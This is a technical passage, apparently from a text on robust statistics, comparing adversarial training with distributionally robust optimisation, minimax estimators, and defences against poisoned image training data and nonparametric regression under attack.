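The exact link between adversarial training and DRO uses the Wasserstein distance. $W_1$, the version introduced earlier, is the average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. $W_2$ uses the root mean square distance instead of the average, and $W_\infty$ uses the longest distance that any mass must move.

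Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that for any fixed model and any $p\ge1$,

$$\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]\ \le\ \max_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

with equality when $p=\infty$. To see why, move every data point to its worst perturbation. No point travels farther than $\varepsilon$, so the resulting distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the sample for every $p$, and its average loss is the left-hand side. For $p=\infty$ the converse holds too. Any distribution in the ball comes from moving mass by at most $\varepsilon$, and no such move can raise a point's loss above its own maximum. Minimising the perturbed training loss is therefore the same as minimising the worst loss over the $W_\infty$ ball around the sample.

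For finite $p$ the attacker has a shared budget, as in robust least squares, and can perturb points more where this does the most damage. Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST against such attackers, storing a perturbation limit for each image. As $p$ rose from 2 to 7, these limits clustered more tightly around the common value of 0.1, as the theory predicts. Against an iterative attack with a separate budget for each image, networks trained on that same kind of attack had the lowest test error, even though the shared-budget attacker is stronger. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may have stopped short of the optimum, or that training against a shared budget may make a model more robust to concentrated perturbations but less robust to separate ones.

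Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) resembles minimax estimation because it chooses the model that minimizes the maximum expected loss over a set of distributions. But minimax estimation fixes the class of possible true distributions before any data arrive, whereas DRO builds its set around the observed sample and does not average over other possible samples.

The $W_\infty$ ball may not contain the true distribution. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. Turning the sample into the true distribution means moving 2% of the mass from 1 to 0. The average distance moved is only 0.02, and $W_2$ is about 0.14, but $W_\infty$ is 1 because it measures the farthest that any mass has to move. With more tosses, the first two distances would shrink towards zero, but $W_\infty$ would stay at 1 unless the numbers of heads and tails were equal.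 Theorists often justify DRO by choosing a ball large enough to contain the true distribution, so that the worst loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true loss. Adversarial training with a small radius generally lacks this justification. Even with it, an upper bound on one rule's loss would not show that no other rule does better.

### Outliers and small shifts

Different kinds of corruption call for different estimators. Under Huber contamination, a small fraction of the data can take any values at all. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far, and for the sample mean, as Blanchet and colleagues point out, it is $1/n$, a single point. Huber's own remedy in 1964 was to replace squared error by a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

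$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12r^2 & |r|<k,\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & |r|\ge k.\end{cases}$$

The expected amount of contamination determines $k$. For normal data with symmetric contamination, Huber proved that this estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples among all estimators that shift along with the data. The estimator is close to the median when $k$ is small and close to the mean when $k$ is large.

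Wasserstein contamination instead allows every point to move a little, as rounding does. Protection against outliers can then be harmful. In a very large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing 5% of the points can shift the mean by any amount but the median by only about 0.07. If an attacker instead moves the points by a root-mean-square distance of 0.1, the mean can shift by at most 0.1, but the attacker can shift the median by about 0.42 by leaving most of the data alone and pushing the points just above the median further up.

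Under this second kind of corruption, the sample mean is exactly minimax. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent observations in $p$ dimensions with unknown mean $\theta$ and total variance at most $p\sigma^2$. An attacker who knows $\theta$ sees the whole sample and moves the points, subject to an average squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$. The smallest worst-case squared error of any estimator is

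$$\Big(\varepsilon+\sigma\sqrt{p/n}\Big)^2,$$

and the mean of the moved points attains it for every $\varepsilon$.

The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. The mean's own root-mean-square error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$, and moving the points by $\varepsilon$ on average can move their mean by no more than $\varepsilon$. For the lower bound, let the data be normal and let the attacker use

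$$X_i'=X_i+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p\sigma^2}}\,(\bar X-\theta).$$

One least favourable perturbation moves all the points by the same vector, in the direction of the error $\bar X - \theta$ of their mean. The distances between points stay the same, and for normal data they carry no information about $\theta$. That leaves the perturbed mean, which is still normally distributed around $\theta$ but with a wider spread. Without further knowledge of $\theta$, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than this mean.

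With $\sigma=1$, $p=1$, $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the minimax risk is $0.6^2=0.36$, compared with 0.01 for clean data. An attacker who must choose each perturbation without seeing the other points can raise the risk only to about 0.26, because the attacker cannot match the perturbations to the error of the sample mean. The sample mean is still minimax against this weaker attacker.

A similar theorem covers linear regression with exact, fixed inputs and an attacker who moves the labels. Ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for the mean squared error of the fitted values, again at every $\varepsilon$. The risk formula is the same, except that $p$ is now the number of coefficients. The worst attack pushes the labels in the direction of the error that least squares already makes. For error in the coefficients, the risk of least squares is within a factor of four of the minimax risk.

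### Adversarial training on three numbers

Since the minimax estimator of a mean is known here, we can compare adversarial training with it directly. What follows is a direct calculation, not a result taken from a paper. Let the model be a single number $\theta$, let the loss be squared error, and let the attacker move each data point by at most $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_i\big(|x_i-\theta|+\varepsilon\big)^2=\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2+2\varepsilon\sum_i|x_i-\theta|+n\varepsilon^2 .$$

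The mean minimises the first sum on the right and the median minimises the second, so the result is a compromise between them. For the data 0, 0, 3, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$4(\theta+\varepsilon)-2(3-\theta+\varepsilon)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

The estimate falls from the mean, 1, to the median, 0, as $\varepsilon$ increases from 0 to 3, and stays at 0 for larger $\varepsilon$. The minimax estimator returns 1 for every $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training differs from it even in this simple problem.

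The mean is also the better choice for this sample. If an attacker moved each point by at most $\varepsilon$, the mean of the original points can be any value from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The sample mean, 1, is the Chebyshev centre of this interval, so it has the smallest worst-case error. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, it is off by at most 0.6, whereas the adversarially trained estimate of 0.8 can be off by 0.8.

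Adversarial training gives a different answer because it minimises the worst total loss, much of which no choice of $\theta$ can avoid. The worst average loss is 3.92 at $\theta=0.8$, slightly below the 3.96 at $\theta=1$. The attacker reaches 3.92 by spreading the points out to $-0.6$, $-0.6$ and $3.6$, whose mean is 0.8. So adversarial training returns the mean of the most spread-out data set the attacker could produce. For estimation, the relevant quantity is the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of the best $\theta$ for the original data. The worst excess loss is $0.8^2=0.64$ for adversarial training and $0.6^2=0.36$ for the mean.

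The optimistic fit errs in the opposite direction. It moves the points closer together, to $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $3-\varepsilon$, and returns $1+\varepsilon/3$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1.5. The minimax estimate is halfway between the two fits' estimates.

A shared budget removes the discrepancy. If the attacker may move the points by a root-mean-square distance of $\varepsilon$, the worst average loss is

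$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2}+\varepsilon\Big)^2,$$

because the worst attack stretches every residual by the same factor. The mean minimises this for every $\varepsilon$. DRO with a $W_2$ ball therefore gives the minimax estimator of the mean, while DRO with a $W_\infty$ ball, which is adversarial training, does not.

The partial resemblance to the median gives little protection against outliers. As long as the estimate doesn't coincide with a data point,

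$$\theta=\bar x+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,(n_+-n_-),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the points above and below $\theta$. For the ten measurements with an outlier at 1,001, this gives $101-0.8\varepsilon$. The radius would have to reach 125 before the estimate came down to 1, and a larger outlier would need a larger radius. In fact the adversarial loss $(|r|+\varepsilon)^2$ has roughly the opposite shape to Huber's. It behaves like absolute error for small residuals and like squared error for large ones, so a distant point still pulls with a force that grows with its distance.

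How much adversarial training loses in large samples depends on the shape of the distribution. For normal data the mean and median coincide, so the adversarially trained estimate, which is a compromise between them, is still centred on the true value. With $\varepsilon$ at half a standard deviation, its variance is about 5% larger than that of the sample mean. In the example with 100 observations and minimax risk 0.36, an attacker who shifts all the points in the direction of the estimator's error can raise its risk to about 0.363, which is less than 1% above the minimax risk.

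When the data are skewed, adversarial training can have a larger error than the sample mean. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has its median at about 0.69, and adversarial training with radius 0.5 approaches 0.905 as the clean sample grows. If an attacker moves every training point down by 0.5, the estimate falls 0.595 below the true mean, a squared error of 0.354. The sample mean has a squared error of 0.25 under the same attack, which is the largest error any attack of this size can cause it in the limit.

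### Precision matrices

Estimating a single number may seem too simple to be representative, but the difference between separate and shared budgets also matters in larger problems. Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, applies adversarial training to the inverse of a covariance matrix. For normal data, an off-diagonal zero in this precision matrix means that two variables are independent once the values of all the others are known, so statisticians use it to map networks of genes or financial assets. The usual likelihood method has no solution when there are more variables than observations. Xie perturbs every observation and solves

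$$\inf_{C\succ0}\Big\{-\log\det C+\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}(x_i+\delta_i)^\top C\,(x_i+\delta_i)\Big\},$$

where $C\succ0$ means that $C$ is positive definite.

Staib and Jegelka treat adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein DRO. Xie proposes the reverse for this problem. According to Xie's theorem, adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations gives exactly the Wasserstein shrinkage estimator, a DRO method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022. With other norms, adversarial training would then cover a wider range of estimators than this DRO method.

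The equivalence does not hold as stated, though, even for a single variable. Suppose the variable has mean zero, the two observations are 1 and 3, and the radius is 1. The adversarial problem replaces the observations by 2 and 4, so its variance estimate is $(4+16)/2=10$. The Wasserstein problem adds the radius to the root mean square of the data, which gives $(\sqrt5+1)^2\approx10.47$. The proof uses one multiplier $\lambda$ for all the observations, which is correct for a shared budget, but separate budgets need one multiplier per observation. In one dimension the two estimates agree only when all the observations have the same absolute value.

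For maximum-norm perturbations, finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, so Xie minimises a convex upper bound. This bound amounts to a penalty on the absolute entries of $C$, with larger weights for variables that take larger values. If the radius shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, where $d$ is the number of variables, and the variables are not too strongly dependent on one another, the method finds the correct pattern of zeros with probability tending to 1.

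As in linear regression, this success depends on a shrinking radius. When the radius is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$, Xie finds that the bias disappears from the limiting distribution only if $\gamma>1/2$. With a fixed radius, the bias remains. For one normal variable with variance 1 and a radius of 0.5, the estimated variance approaches about 2.05, so the estimated precision is less than half its true value.

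### Training examples that an attacker has moved

The case that adversarial training protects against corrupted training data is stronger for prediction, where total loss is often the right score. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider "delusive attacks", in which an attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that a model trained on them will fail on clean ones. Removing mislabelled examples does not help, because the labels are correct.

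Let $D$ be the original distribution and $\hat D$ the one that the attacker has produced by moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Tao and colleagues prove that every classifier $f$ satisfies

$$R_0(f,D)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f,\hat D),$$

where $R_0$ is the ordinary risk and $R_\varepsilon$ the adversarial risk. The proof takes one line. Each original input lies within $\varepsilon$ of its moved version, so its loss is at most the largest loss in the ball around the moved version, and averaging over the data gives the result. Adversarial training on the corrupted data therefore minimises an upper bound on the risk that matters.

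By the $W_\infty$ equivalence, $R_\varepsilon(f,\hat D)$ is also the largest ordinary risk over all distributions that the attacker could have started from. A learner who knew $\hat D$ exactly and wanted the smallest worst-case total loss would therefore minimise $R_\varepsilon(f,\hat D)$. This is close to set-membership estimation, with a set of feasible distributions in place of a set of feasible signals. It is consistent with the example of the three numbers, where adversarial training had the smallest worst-case total loss but a larger worst-case excess loss. Having only a finite sample from $\hat D$ adds the usual sampling error.

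The bound can still be far above the risk under the actual $D$. In general it lies between $R_0(f,D)$ and $R_{2\varepsilon}(f,D)$, because a point within $\varepsilon$ of the moved input can be up to $2\varepsilon$ from the original. A model of two Gaussian classes from Tao and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature has mean $y$, and each of $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$. Each feature has independent noise with variance 1. Let $\eta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, and let the attacker change each feature by at most $0.02$. The following figures come from the normal distribution function.

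On clean data, the best classifier combines all the features and is right 92.1% of the time. An attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature in the training data to $-\eta y$, so that these features point to the wrong class. The best classifier for the corrupted data is right only 50% of the time on clean data. Adversarial training with radius 0.02 ignores features whose means are smaller than the radius, so it uses only the strong feature and is right 84.1% of the time. Its bound on the error is 16.4%, close to the true error of 15.9%.

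The attacker could also make the weak features look more useful than they are by raising their means to $3\eta y$. Ordinary training then gives them too much weight and reaches 89.7% accuracy. Adversarial training in effect subtracts 0.02 from each mean, which nearly restores the original weights and brings the accuracy back to 92.1%.

If there was no attack, adversarial training with the same radius still discards the weak features, and the error is 15.9% instead of 7.9%. The classifier with the 7.9% error has an adversarial risk of 50.6%, more than six times its true risk, so a learner who minimises the bound rejects it. The learner cannot tell from $\hat D$ alone whether it was necessary to discard the weak features.

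Experiments with real images show a similar pattern. Tao and colleagues changed each pixel value in the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, trained networks on the changed images, and measured accuracy on clean test images. The table gives the percentage correct for a ResNet-18, a standard image network. L2C is an earlier attack that trains a separate network to produce the changes.

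| Training images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| L2C attack | 15.8 | 17.1 | 82.8 |
| Changed to resemble a wrong class | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 |
| Changed to strengthen the right class | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| One misleading pattern per class | 9.4 | 10.5 | 86.4 |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.6 | 14.4 | 83.2 |
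| One random pattern per class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 |

Adding the same pattern to every image of a class, even a random pattern, reduces the accuracy of ordinary training to 10%, which is what guessing would score with ten classes. The network learns the pattern and ignores the objects. Tao and colleagues generated these patterns in about six seconds, while L2C took more than five days. Adversarial training restores most of the accuracy in every case. Random noise hardly helps here, although it worked very well for denoising.

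The first row shows that the defence lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points when nobody has tampered with the data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) likewise found that adversarial training defeats its attack, but calls the defence suboptimal because of the severe drop in accuracy on clean data and the computation required. These experiments compare training methods with each other, so they do not show how much accuracy the best possible defence would keep.

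The theorem also requires the defender's radius to be at least as large as the attacker's. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that if the attacker's radius exceeds the defender's by enough, a linear rule can separate the classes even after the defender's perturbations, so the network can still learn the attacker's patterns instead of the objects. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with a radius of 2 failed against changes of size 8, both on a scale from 0 to 255. In practice, a radius somewhat smaller than the attacker's can be enough. When Tao and colleagues used Euclidean changes of size 0.5, the best radius was about 0.4 against the misleading and helpful class patterns and about 0.25 against changes tailored to each image. Against the random patterns, a radius of about 0.1 undid much of the damage.

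The shape of the perturbation set can matter more than its size. Tao and colleagues also used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half is enough to identify the class. A VGG-16 network trained normally on two classes relies on the digit alone, so its accuracy is only 49.1% when the digits are replaced at random. Adversarial training that perturbed both halves by up to 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the accuracy only to 51.6%. The accuracy rose to 91.2% when the training attack could change the digit completely but not the photograph. Choosing that perturbation set required knowing in advance which half of the image was unreliable.

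## Optimal error rates for regression, and whether neural networks reach them

Most of the exact results so far concern linear rules or single numbers, but people use adversarial training mainly for neural networks, which can represent far more complicated functions. Statisticians study such flexible models through nonparametric regression, which assumes no formula for the true function and limits only how rough it can be. The training data are clean again, and the attacker moves future inputs by up to a distance $r$. Peng and Yang derived the fastest rate at which the worst-case error can shrink in this setting, and other methods can be compared with that rate.

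### The two terms of the minimax rate

The inputs fill a $d$-dimensional unit cube fairly evenly, and the label noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A number $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true function $f$. For $\beta\le1$, the values of $f$ at two points a small distance $t$ apart differ by at most a constant times $t^\beta$, so $\beta=1$ means that the slope is bounded. Larger values of $\beta$ put similar limits on the derivatives. With squared error, the smallest worst-case adversarial risk that any estimator can achieve is of order

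$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The second term is the classical minimax rate without an attack. To see where it comes from, suppose we estimate $f$ at a point by averaging the labels within a distance $h$. There are about $nh^d$ such labels, so the noise contributes a squared error of order $1/(nh^d)$. The variation of $f$ over the neighbourhood contributes order $h^{2\beta}$ (for $\beta>1$, this requires fitting a polynomial instead of averaging). The two contributions balance at $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. With $\beta=1$, $d=2$ and $n=10{,}000$, this gives $h=0.1$, so each neighbourhood contains about 100 points and both contributions are about 0.01.

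Knowing $f$ exactly does not remove the first term. Let $f(x)=x$ in one dimension, with evenly spread inputs. The attacker can move both $x-r$ and $x+r$ to $x$, where any prediction has an average squared error of at least $r^2$ over the two inputs. Apart from edge effects, no rule can therefore have an adversarial risk below $r^2$. A rougher function, with $\beta<1$, can change by order $r^\beta$ over a distance $r$, which is more than $r$ when $r$ is small. Smoothness beyond $\beta=1$ does not reduce this term, because $f(x)=x$ is infinitely smooth and still changes by $r$ over that distance.

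The two terms are equal at a critical radius of $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta\le1$ and $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta>1$. In the example above, this radius is about 0.1, up to constants that the theory does not determine. A weaker attack leaves the rate unchanged. Under a stronger attack, the attack term dominates and more data hardly helps. The critical radius is largest at $\beta=1$. With the same $n$ and $d$, it is about 0.046 at both $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=2$. Above $\beta=1$, smoother functions are easier to estimate without an attack, so a smaller attack is enough to dominate the error.

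Peng and Yang's lower bound depends little on the shape of the perturbation set. It only requires that the attacker can shift inputs along one fixed direction by a distance proportional to $r$, so the set may be thin or non-convex.

### Estimators that attain the rate

An estimator can have low average error but no robustness. Peng and Yang describe an estimator of the zero function on $[0,1]$ that is accurate everywhere except at about $e^n$ evenly spaced points. A new input almost never lands exactly on one of these points, so the ordinary risk is unaffected, but an attacker who can shift the input by $e^{-n}$ can always reach one.

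To rule out such cases, they split the adversarial risk into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\sup_{x'}|\hat f(x')-f(X)|^2\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E\sup_{x'}|\hat f(x')-f(x')|^2+2\,\mathbb E\sup_{x'}|f(x')-f(X)|^2,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the points that the attacker can reach from $X$. The last part depends on $f$ alone. The other is the estimator's error at the worst point near a typical input, so a robust estimator needs to be uniformly accurate over small regions.

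Their piecewise local polynomial estimator has this property. It divides the cube into cells of width about $h$, fits one polynomial around the centre of each cell by weighted least squares on nearby training points, and uses that polynomial for every input in the cell. It adds a small ridge penalty only where the fit would otherwise be unstable. The width $h$ is the larger of $r$ and $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, up to constants, so stronger attacks require wider cells. This choice requires knowing $r$ and $\beta$. A second version selects its settings from the data by Lepski's method, which compares fits at different widths, and its error rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

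Another estimator comes from work on the sup-norm error, which is the largest error over all inputs. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, show that if $f$ is known, the best prediction at $x'$ is the midpoint of the highest and lowest values that $f$ takes within the attacker's reach (the Chebyshev centre of the possible answers). When $f$ is unknown, they estimate it by a standard method and take the same midpoint of the estimate. The risk is at most the standard method's sup-norm risk plus the loss that remains when $f$ is known. Every estimator's worst-case risk is at least the larger of the best possible values of these two quantities. The midpoint rule is therefore within a factor of two of minimax under attack if the standard method is exactly minimax without an attack.

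Neither estimator minimises a perturbed training loss.

### Label noise and the TRADES objective

Peng and Yang's attacker does not see the noise in the new label. The attacker in adversarial training does see it, and in linear regression this pushed the coefficients too far towards zero. The TRADES objective treats the noise differently. With squared error and equal weights, it is

$$T(\hat f)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat f(X)-Y\big)^2+\sup_{x'}\big(\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

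The label appears only in the unperturbed term. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, it adds the constant $\sigma^2$ and does not affect which function is best. Writing $R$ for the adversarial risk measured against $f$, Peng and Yang prove that

$$\tfrac15\big(T-\sigma^2\big)\ \le\ R\ \le\ 2\big(T-\sigma^2\big).$$

To prove this, let $a^2$ be the ordinary risk and $b^2$ the second term of $T$, so that $T-\sigma^2=a^2+b^2$. The error under attack is at most the ordinary error plus the change in the prediction that the attack causes, and the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so $R\le2(a^2+b^2)$. In the other direction, $a^2\le R$ because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Both $\hat f(x')$ and $\hat f(X)$ differ from $f(X)$ by at most the worst error under attack, so they differ from each other by at most twice that error, and $b^2\le4R$.

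The function with the lowest $T$ therefore has an adversarial risk within a factor of ten of the minimum. For linear models with Gaussian inputs, the factor falls to about 1.80, because $T-\sigma^2$ then equals the objective that Dohmatob and Scetbon obtained by dropping the middle term. So in the earlier example, where the noise is as strong as the signal, TRADES with unlimited data gives the same coefficients as their rule and a lower noiseless risk than adversarial training.

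These factors describe the objective with unlimited data, so they do not bound the error of a network trained on a finite sample. Image classifiers use TRADES with a classification loss instead of squared error.

### When the input moves and the label stays put

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-norm convergence of deep neural network estimator for nonparametric regression*, constructs a case in which adversarial training never approaches the true function. The true function depends only on the first coordinate of the input. It is $-1$ below 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6, and stays at 1 above that. Every training input has a first coordinate of 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and the label noise is at most 0.1.

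The training radius is 0.5, so the attack can move 0.3 to anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and 0.7 to anywhere between 0.2 and 1. Both training inputs lie in the overlap of these ranges, where the same prediction has to fit labels near $-1$ and labels near 1. The best compromise is about 0, which is wrong by about 1 at both inputs. A larger sample or a different architecture would not change this. The error arises because the label stays the same when the attack moves the input to a point where the true function has a different value.

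Adversarial training is statistically inconsistent here, because it does not converge to the true function as the sample grows, but it does minimise the adversarial risk. The true function has an adversarial risk of 4, because an attacker can move 0.3 to 0.7 and cause an error of 2. The trained function's risk is about 1, and no function can do better, because the attacker can move both inputs to the same point. The trained function also agrees with the midpoint rule, which gives 0 everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

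At a fixed radius, the true function and the robust optimum usually differ. By the midpoint formula, the true function's sup-norm error under attack is at most twice the smallest possible, and Imaizumi's example reaches that limit. A minimax rate ignores constant factors, so it does not distinguish between the two functions.

Imaizumi's correction lets the label move with the input. A first estimator $\hat Y$, such as an average over nearest neighbours, smooths the labels and supplies a value at every point. The network then minimises

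$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{\|x'-X_i\|\le r}\big(\hat Y(x')-f_\theta(x')\big)^2 .$$

This method uses perturbations to estimate $f$, and the radius need not correspond to any real attacker. Ordinary least squares can miss a narrow spike in the network's error that falls between training points. With perturbations, the spike raises the loss at every training input within $r$ of it, so a small perturbed loss implies a small error everywhere. In two dimensions, with evenly spread inputs and a maximum-norm radius of $1/8$, a spike away from the edges affects the loss at about one input in 16.

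Imaizumi proves that a network of suitable size, trained exactly in this way, has an expected squared sup-norm error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the minimax rate. But the theorem requires the smoothed labels to converge to $f$ at that rate in the sup-norm already, so it shows only that the network preserves the rate of the first estimator. The bound also multiplies the squared error of the smoothed labels by $r^{-2d}$, which is more than four trillion when $r=1/8$ and $d=7$.

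In simulations, Imaizumi trained small networks on three functions of 1, 2 and 7 variables, with 400 to 1,600 samples, and estimated the largest error from 10,000 random test points. In nearly all cases, the error of the corrected method fell as the sample grew. Adversarial training without the correction did as well on some functions and worse on others. Least squares improved more slowly or not at all. The smoothed labels were averages over only three neighbours, although the theory requires the number of neighbours to grow with the sample.

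A user who faces a real attacker with the same fixed radius may be better off without the correction. If the function in the example stays the same but the inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, Imaizumi's theorem applies and corrected training recovers the true function. With $r=0.5$, the true function has an adversarial risk of 3.33, compared with 0.87 for a model that always predicts 0.

### Very wide networks trained without an attacker

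Since uniform accuracy is enough for the minimax rate, a network might reach that rate without adversarial training. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that extremely wide networks can do so. They use Sobolev smoothness classes, which limit the average squared size of the derivatives instead of the maximum. The minimax rate has the same form as before, with the Sobolev smoothness $s$ in place of $\beta$.

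As a network's hidden layers become wider, gradient descent changes each weight less and less. In the limit, training is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It makes the fitted function at every training time explicit, so Hou and colleagues can calculate when to stop. For $s>d/2$, training with ordinary squared error up to time

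$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$$

attains the adversarial minimax rate. (Time here is the idealised time of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.) The stopping time does not depend on $r$, so the same network attains the rate at every radius. Early stopping keeps the fitted function smooth, and a smooth function that is accurate on average cannot be far off over a whole neighbourhood.

If training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the smoothest function that passes through every noisy label, with smoothness measured by the kernel's norm. Hou and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk grows at least as fast as $\log(nr^d)$ when $nr^d$ tends to infinity. Here $nr^d$ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The attacker can move a new input to whichever of these points has the label with the largest error, and the network returns that label. With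 normal noise, the largest of 100 errors is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, and the largest of 10,000 is about 4.

The proof also covers training that stops at a finite time, provided $t>n^{6/d+1}$. For $d=2$, $s=1.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, the optimal stopping time is about 250, whereas the theorem guarantees damage only after $10^{16}$. In experiments the damage appeared much earlier. Hou and colleagues tracked the adversarial risk on a noisy sine curve, on a five-dimensional version of it and on the diabetes records from the linear regression experiments. In all three cases the risk fell and then rose again. It rose dramatically in one dimension and levelled off at a higher value in the others. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten points, and the fitted curve had sharp peaks at the noisy labels. Averaging the predictions over randomly shifted inputs kept the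 risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two data sets.

Ordinary networks are much narrower than this theory assumes, and they learn features during training, which a fixed kernel cannot do. In the wide limit, adversarial training still requires early stopping. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Fu and Wang in which prolonged adversarial training makes very wide networks less robust.

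### Any method that fits the noise

Without an attack, some estimators that fit noisy labels exactly still attain the minimax rate, because they follow a good estimate nearly everywhere and jump to the noisy labels only in tiny regions around the training points. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* proves that no such estimator attains the minimax rate once the attack exceeds a small threshold. For estimators whose residuals are all at most some constant multiple of the noise level, the best possible adversarial risk has an extra term of order $nr^d$ while $nr^d$ is small. The risk stops converging to zero when $nr^d$ reaches order 1, and grows like $\log(nr^d)$ when $nr^d$ is large.

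The following table shows the consequences for $\beta=1$, $d=2$, $n=10{,}000$ and noise variance 1. It sets all unknown constants to 1, so the entries are only orders of magnitude.

| Radius | Best risk of any estimator | Best risk of an interpolating estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | about 5 |

The attack begins to dominate the error at a radius of about 0.1 for the best estimators and about 0.001 for interpolating estimators. The limit for interpolating estimators holds whatever architecture they use.

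A model avoids the damage if it is allowed residuals of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ times the noise level. Residuals of that size are about as large as the largest noise value in the sample, so such a model hardly interpolates. If the allowed residuals grow more slowly than this and the radius is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the risk shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$.

More data can make an interpolating method less robust, because it puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. The paper calls this the curse of sample size. In simulations with the function $x+\cos(3x)$ and an attack radius of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 lowered the median adversarial loss of a local polynomial fit from 0.191 to 0.121. With the same increase, the median loss of an interpolating fit that attains the minimax rate without an attack rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

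A neural network predicting the fuel consumption of 392 cars showed a similar pattern. With only weight and horsepower as inputs, its ordinary test error rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while its adversarial error at radius 0.1 rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The adversarial error was lowest after 20 epochs, earlier than the ordinary error, which was lowest after 30. The adversarial error rose less when the network used all the predictors. The theory suggests this is because training points are farther apart in higher dimensions, so a perturbation can reach fewer of them.

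### Adversarial training can also fit the noise

Adversarial training discourages interpolation when perturbation balls overlap, because no function can match two different labels at the same point. At smaller radii it does not, as the following calculation shows. Suppose 10,000 training inputs are spread at random over the unit square, the Euclidean radius is 0.002, and the model can represent any function.

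About 60% of the training inputs have no other training input within 0.004, so their balls overlap no others. Exact adversarial training brings the loss on such an input to zero by making the model predict its noisy label throughout the ball. About 7.6% of new inputs fall inside one of these isolated balls, where the model's error is essentially the label noise. With noise variance 1, this adds about 0.076 to the risk even without an attack.

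If the radius shrinks like $0.2/\sqrt n$, that 7.6% stays the same at every sample size, although the minimax rate tends to zero. Adversarial training with an unrestricted model is therefore not minimax optimal along this sequence of radii. Peng and Yang's question remains open for models with restricted complexity, such as a network whose size grows slowly with the sample or one whose training is stopped early.

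### Guarantees for adversarially trained networks

*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu and colleagues) gives upper bounds for networks of this restricted kind. The bounds assume exact minimisation of the perturbed training loss over networks with a limited Lipschitz constant . For absolute error and other losses with bounded slope, the adversarial risk exceeds that of the best function in the smoothness class by at most order

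$$n^{-\beta/(2d+3\beta)}+r\,n^{-(d+3\beta-1)/(2d+3\beta)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\beta=1$ and $d=2$, this is $n^{-1/7}+r\,n^{-4/7}$. Both terms tend to zero, so the network approaches the robust optimum for a fixed radius. Convergence may be slow, since $n^{-1/7}$ is still about 0.27 at $n=10{,}000$.

The corresponding bound on the excess ordinary risk is $n^{-1/7}+r$. The $r$ term does not shrink with more data, which is consistent with Imaizumi's finding that adversarial training at a fixed radius can fail to converge to the true function.

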